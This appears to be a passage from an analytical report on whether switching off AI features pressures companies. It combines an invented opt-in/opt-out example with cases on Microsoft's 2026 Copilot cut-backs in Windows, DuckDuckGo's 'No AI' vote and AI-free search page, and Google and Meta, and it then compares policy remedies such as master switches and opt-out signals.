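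A company may not learn that some users have switched a feature off. People who switch off AI for privacy reasons are also likely to switch off diagnostics, the reports a product sends about how people use it. Kochar and colleagues found that 12 of 29 products let users limit these reports. When they do, the company's statistics will over-represent people who don't mind AI or diagnostics. With a cloud feature, the company can see that someone sends no requests, but that person may have refused the feature or just never needed it.

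Refusals may also cost a company too little to matter. Suppose each person who has the feature on is worth $1 a year to the company, and each customer who leaves the product altogether costs it $50. The 67 refusals would then cost it $67, not much more than losing one customer. Microsoft, for example, keeps what an owner has already paid for Windows even if they uninstall Copilot.

### What silence means when the feature is off

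Now suppose the feature is off by default. Of the 600 people who don't object to it, 250 want it and 350 don't care. As before, those who want it have to know about the switch, try to use it, succeed, and keep the setting through updates. About 42 of them end up with the feature on.

| | On by default | Off by default |
|---|---|---|
| People with the feature on | 933 | 42 |
| People who have it but object | 333 | 0 |
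| People who would like it but don't have it | 0 | 208 |

The company misjudges some people under either default. Treating silence as acceptance (opt-out) leaves 333 people with a feature they object to, while treating it as refusal (opt-in) leaves 208 people without a feature they would like.

If a feature is on by default, the company gains when the switch is hard to find, but if it is off by default, the company loses users to every hurdle and so has a reason to tell people about the switch and make it simple. It is also much better placed to do this than the users are. The danger is that it will keep prompting people who have already said no.

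The example also shows why companies resist opt-in defaults. Changing the default would cost this company $891 a year, as much as losing about 18 of its 1,000 customers. A scandal that might drive away 20 customers could persuade it to make the change, but 67 people quietly changing a setting won't.

### Microsoft's 2026 cut-backs in Windows

Microsoft changed Recall's default in 2024 before any customer could switch the feature off, so the change was mostly due to security research and public complaints. Its later decision to remove some Copilot buttons from Windows is a better test of whether switching features off restrains companies, because people already had the buttons and could act on their dislike, at least by uninstalling the Copilot app.

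On 10 November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows, wrote on X that it was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. He received more than 400 replies, almost all hostile, before he turned off comments, according to The Stack's *We have work to do, admits Windows president after agentic fury*. Many people wanted Microsoft to fix existing problems with Windows first.

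Davuluri answered a few days later. Tom's Hardware's *Windows boss posts lacklustre response to agentic OS backlash* quotes him saying that Microsoft weighs its "product feedback systems" against what it hears directly, and that the two "don't always match". He didn't explain the difference. The internal systems may have made the AI features look more popular than they were, as in the invented example, or the people who reply to executives on X may be unusually hostile to AI, or both.

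The replies seem to have had an effect. Windows Central's *Microsoft is reevaluating its AI efforts on Windows 11* cited people familiar with the company's plans, who said Microsoft was considering which AI features to simplify or remove. Jud (2026), in *Insider*, summarised the same report and added that Microsoft had paused work on new Copilot buttons.

On 20 March 2026, Microsoft published *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter from Davuluri to Windows testers. In it, Microsoft promised to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. This was one of seven immediate changes, which also included a movable taskbar and fewer interruptions from updates. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Dials Back Copilot* (2026) noted that the letter followed months of criticism over buggy updates as well as unwanted AI. Microsoft had already quietly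 shelved some Copilot features in Settings and File Explorer, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft rolls back some of its Copilot AI bloat on Windows*, a summary of a TechCrunch article.

| Product | What Microsoft did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Snipping Tool and Photos | Removed the "Ask Copilot" button | The separate Copilot app |
| Notepad | Replaced the Copilot icon with a "Writing Tools" label | The writing tools |
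| Widgets | Removed the Copilot integration | The widgets, with fewer interruptions by default |
| Xbox | Began ending Copilot on mobile and stopped developing it for consoles | Copilot in Microsoft's other products |
| File Explorer | Began retiring eight right-click Copilot actions | One "Ask Copilot" action, and the old ones in OneDrive |

Microsoft rolled out the changes to Snipping Tool, Photos and Notepad gradually in the spring, according to its *Windows quality update* (2026). In Notepad, the company changed only the icon and its label. The new label describes what the button does more accurately, but people who didn't want the AI still had to switch it off.

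Counting only buttons is most misleading for the change to File Explorer. Since September 2025, people with Copilot Premium, the paid version, could right-click a file in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, and ask Copilot to summarise it, compare it with another file or extract its text. In October 2026 Microsoft announced that it would remove the eight Copilot actions from the right-click menu between mid-November and December. Miranda (2026), in *Microsoft recula con la IA en Windows 11*, described this as Microsoft backing down. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* also called it a cut-back and connected it with anger online, where people were calling the company "Microslop".

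Microsoft said only that it was "simplifying" how people use Copilot with their files, which looks like the more accurate description. Topedia Blog's *"Ask Copilot" replaces Copilot actions in Windows File Explorer* (2026) explains that the single "Ask Copilot" action that replaces the eight also works for people without the paid version and for files that aren't in OneDrive. More people can therefore use Copilot from the menu, and with more of their files. If someone uses it on a file stored only on their PC, Copilot uploads a copy to OneDrive. One improvement is that the new action belongs to the Copilot desktop app, so uninstalling the app should remove it.

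By the end of July, many of the promised improvements to Windows had reached only testers. Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) said they would start to reach ordinary PCs more widely in the autumn. That same year, Microsoft added an AI agent to the Settings app and planned to install the Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically on many PCs outside Europe. The company became more careful about where Copilot appeared, but it didn't clearly reduce the amount of AI in Windows.

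### Why Microsoft gave way

Microsoft credits user feedback, and the timing supports this. The company hasn't published how many people uninstalled Copilot or turned off its buttons, so there is no way to tell whether those decisions contributed. Microsoft may also have noticed that few people clicked the buttons, which a company can learn without offering an off switch.

Sales probably mattered too. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's business customers, pointed out that holiday-season results had just confirmed that AI features and Copilot+ PCs weren't increasing sales of new Windows PCs. If they had been, Microsoft would have had a much better reason to ignore the replies to Davuluri.

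The decision about Xbox was also partly commercial. On 5 May Xbox's new head, Asha Sharma, wrote that it would retire features that "don't align with where we're headed", according to Engadget's *Xbox is ditching Microsoft's Copilot AI*. She talked about getting the business back on track and reducing friction for players and developers. She had previously run one of Microsoft's AI divisions, so she was unlikely to be hostile to AI.

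The best explanation for the 2026 changes is that complaints drew attention to features that weren't earning much, and removing a few buttons was an easy way to respond. Neither security research nor any law seems to have forced the changes. They are encouraging for people who complain, but they are little guide to whether Microsoft would give up an AI feature that made money.

### DuckDuckGo's vote

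DuckDuckGo held an online vote from 16 to 26 January 2026 on whether people wanted AI, with two possible answers, "Yes AI" and "No AI". According to a copy of the results page on Feedbagel, 90% of the 175,354 votes were for "No AI".

The result can't show what share of the public, or even of DuckDuckGo's users, objects to AI. Anyone could vote, although TechSpot described the vote as one for the company's user base. People with strong opinions had the most reason to take part, and the way the vote began made this self-selection worse. DuckDuckGo explained in *Duck Tales*, an interview between two employees, that it had hidden a link to the vote on its AI-free search page as a test. Someone found the link and shared it on the social network Bluesky, and 10,000 votes arrived within an hour or two. By the time DuckDuckGo began promoting the vote, almost 50,000 votes had been cast, more than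 a quarter of the final total.

On 21 January, with just over 85,000 votes in, 93% were for "No AI". The final figure was 90%, so only about 87% of the later votes were for "No AI". That is still overwhelming, but the drop suggests that the result depended somewhat on who had heard about the vote. The employees acknowledged that a yes-or-no question also can't record that someone wants translation but not a chatbot. They said the point was to start a conversation about choice, but the vote was also good advertising for the company, which offers that choice.

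DuckDuckGo's AI-free page, noai.duckduckgo.com, turns off the company's AI answers, removes buttons that lead to its chatbot and hides as many AI-generated images as it can. DuckDuckGo says on its help pages that all its AI features are off there, so switching to that address works as a master switch for AI in its search. The company later released extensions for Chrome and Firefox that make the page the default search engine, so people don't have to remember the address.

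This is also the clearest case of a company responding to people who used an off switch. The page had existed for about six months before the vote, and one of the employees said the campaign grew partly out of noticing that people were using and talking about it. But DuckDuckGo, unlike Microsoft and Google, had a reason to welcome refusals, because everyone who dislikes Google's AI summaries is a potential customer.

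### Leaving Google

In May 2026 Google gave those people another reason to leave when it announced at its developer conference that AI would become the centre of its search engine, with tools that answer questions directly and agents that keep working in the background. The Next Web reported that Google planned to replace its traditional list of links, and that some users saw this as the end of the search engine they had used for two decades.

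DuckDuckGo said its US app installs then averaged 18.1% higher over six days than a week earlier, and visits to the AI-free page rose by 22.7%, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo reports a surge in installs*. Visits remained high beyond the first week. They tripled on 28 May and were about 84% above their previous average by 2 June, according to Manila Bulletin's *DuckDuckGo's 'No AI' search is surging* (2026). Some of that increase may be due to the new extensions, which send every search from the browser's address bar to the page.

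DuckDuckGo, a much smaller company than Google, reported the increase in percentages and didn't say how many people they represent. An increase that matters to DuckDuckGo may be too small for Google to notice, and Google didn't add an off switch for ordinary users afterwards. People who left Google got search without AI, but there is no sign that their leaving changed Google's search for those who stayed.

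### Features that stayed

Google has kept AI Overviews and Meta has kept the Meta AI button in WhatsApp despite heavy criticism. Neither feature has an off switch, so people who dislike them can't show it by turning them off. They can complain, work around the feature or stop using the product.

| Case | Result | Switching off | Public complaint | Security research | Business customers | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
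| Recall, 2024 | Off by default | Impossible before launch | Important | Important | Little evidence | Regulators asked questions |
| Copilot in Windows, 2026 | Some buttons removed | No published evidence | Important | No clear role | Little evidence | No clear role |
| DuckDuckGo's AI-free page | Expanded | Some influence | Some influence | None | None | None |
| AI Overviews | Stayed | No switch | Little effect | No clear role | Some schools removed them | Helped publishers |
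| Meta AI in WhatsApp | Stayed | No switch | Little effect | No clear role | No clear role | Helped rival assistants |

Google didn't give an AI-free version of Search to the American schools that objected to its AI, although business customers might seem the most promising source of pressure, since one school district can speak for a great many students. The law has had real effects on both Google and Meta, but lawmakers and regulators were mainly protecting publishers and competitors, so people who wanted less AI gained little.

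One likely reason complaints worked on Microsoft and not on Google or Meta is that Microsoft had less to lose. It could delete a button from Snipping Tool without changing its plans for Copilot, whereas Google has rebuilt its main product around AI answers. WhatsApp is also unusually hard to leave, because a person who switches to Signal has to persuade their friends to switch too. With so few cases, though, these explanations are partly guesswork. The list also leaves out any feature that a company dropped quietly because people kept turning it off, so outsiders might never hear about it if the check does sometimes work well.

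### Comparing the remedies

The remedies people most often propose each fix a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in by default | People don't get features without agreeing | Some miss features they would value |
| Master switch | Less effort, and it covers future features | People may lose useful features too |
| Opt-out signal for AI | One choice reaches many companies | Needs a standard and enforcement |
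| Administrator policies | One informed person can protect many others | Users may have no say |
| Published opt-out rates | Outsiders can see refusals | Figures are easy to misread or manipulate |

Making features opt-in is the most direct remedy. A serious objection is that this would hide them from people who would like them but never look in the settings. Even DuckDuckGo, whose voters rejected AI by nine to one, says that its own surveys and other research show that AI answers improve its search engine. The objection is strongest for features like scam detection, but weak for a chatbot button, because someone who wants a chatbot can easily find one.

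A company can avoid much of this loss by asking everyone during setup, with equally prominent "yes" and "no" buttons and neither selected in advance. The 250 people in the invented example who would like the feature could then get it without searching for a switch, and the 400 who object could refuse just as easily. This works well for one important feature, such as Recall. If every app asked about every feature, people would soon click through without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

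A master switch is easier to use than separate settings. If it raised the share who succeed in the example from 70% to 95%, and no update ever reset it, the company would see 114 refusals instead of 67. It still wouldn't see most objectors, because they wouldn't know about the switch or wouldn't bother to use it. A master switch also gives the company less precise information. If someone turns off nine Copilot features one at a time and keeps the tenth, Microsoft can learn which one they value, whereas turning off everything at once shows only that they don't want AI. For most people, the convenience is worth that loss of detail, particularly if the switch allows exceptions, as Firefox's does.

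Legislators can protect people's choices without deciding which features are good. California's AB 2561, for example, forbids companies to undo certain privacy settings. A similar law could require a working off switch, or a notice showing where it is. Users would still make the decisions, and the regulator would only have to check that their choices took effect.

### Signals, administrators and published figures

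An opt-out signal would let a person refuse AI once instead of in every product, but two earlier privacy signals fared poorly. The Platform for Privacy Preferences let websites describe their data practices in a form that browsers could read, but nobody enforced it and few sites adopted it. Do Not Track let browsers ask sites not to track people across the web. It relied on companies to regulate themselves, and Kochar and colleagues say it failed for the same reason. They prefer the model of Global Privacy Control, an opt-out signal that California requires businesses to obey. Attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have enforced it, and compliance is slowly improving.

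Kochar and colleagues tried extending this signal to AI agents. This is difficult because an agent often passes a task to other agents, and the user may know only the first. In one demonstration, a user asked for help planning a trip to Japan, and the software attached the user's preference to every message between the agents. The system stored nothing about the trip after the conversation, and the user still got the same itinerary. In another demonstration, an agent researched a phone on eight publishers' websites. The publishers that respected the signal stopped recording the visits, but the AI provider's record hardly changed.

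These demonstrations used the signal to control what happens to data. A signal that refused AI features altogether would need a legal definition of an AI feature, and software outside the browser would have to recognise the signal. The researchers' list of preferences includes refusing to have an AI agent added to a product. But the two main standards that agents use to communicate have no field for privacy preferences, so the researchers had to put the signal in a general-purpose field. Unless a law required companies to honour an AI signal, most would probably ignore it, as they did Do Not Track.

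Administrator policies already work in many organisations. They solve the problems of knowledge and effort, because one trained person can turn off a feature on ten thousand PCs. The company that ships the feature is also more likely to listen to a customer that size. The drawback is that employees and students have to accept the administrator's choice, even when it is to turn on an AI feature they don't want. Giving home users the same policies would help the minority who understand them, and Microsoft could do it fairly cheaply where the policy already exists. It wouldn't help most people, who are unlikely to open the Group Policy Editor.

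Publishing opt-out rates would be the easiest remedy to try. Only the company knows how many people have refused a feature, so it can call the feature popular and nobody else can check. A company whose switch is hard to find could report a misleadingly low rate, so companies would also have to publish how many people had seen the switch and, ideally, how many accepted the feature when they had to choose. They would need to count refusals without collecting more data from people who had turned off diagnostics, perhaps by surveying a sample of volunteers.

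Companies would object, with some justification, that such figures are commercially sensitive, because competitors could use them to decide which features to copy. Reporting the figures a year late would reduce that problem, but it would also make them less useful to anyone deciding whether to complain about a new feature, because by then many who disliked it may have got used to it.
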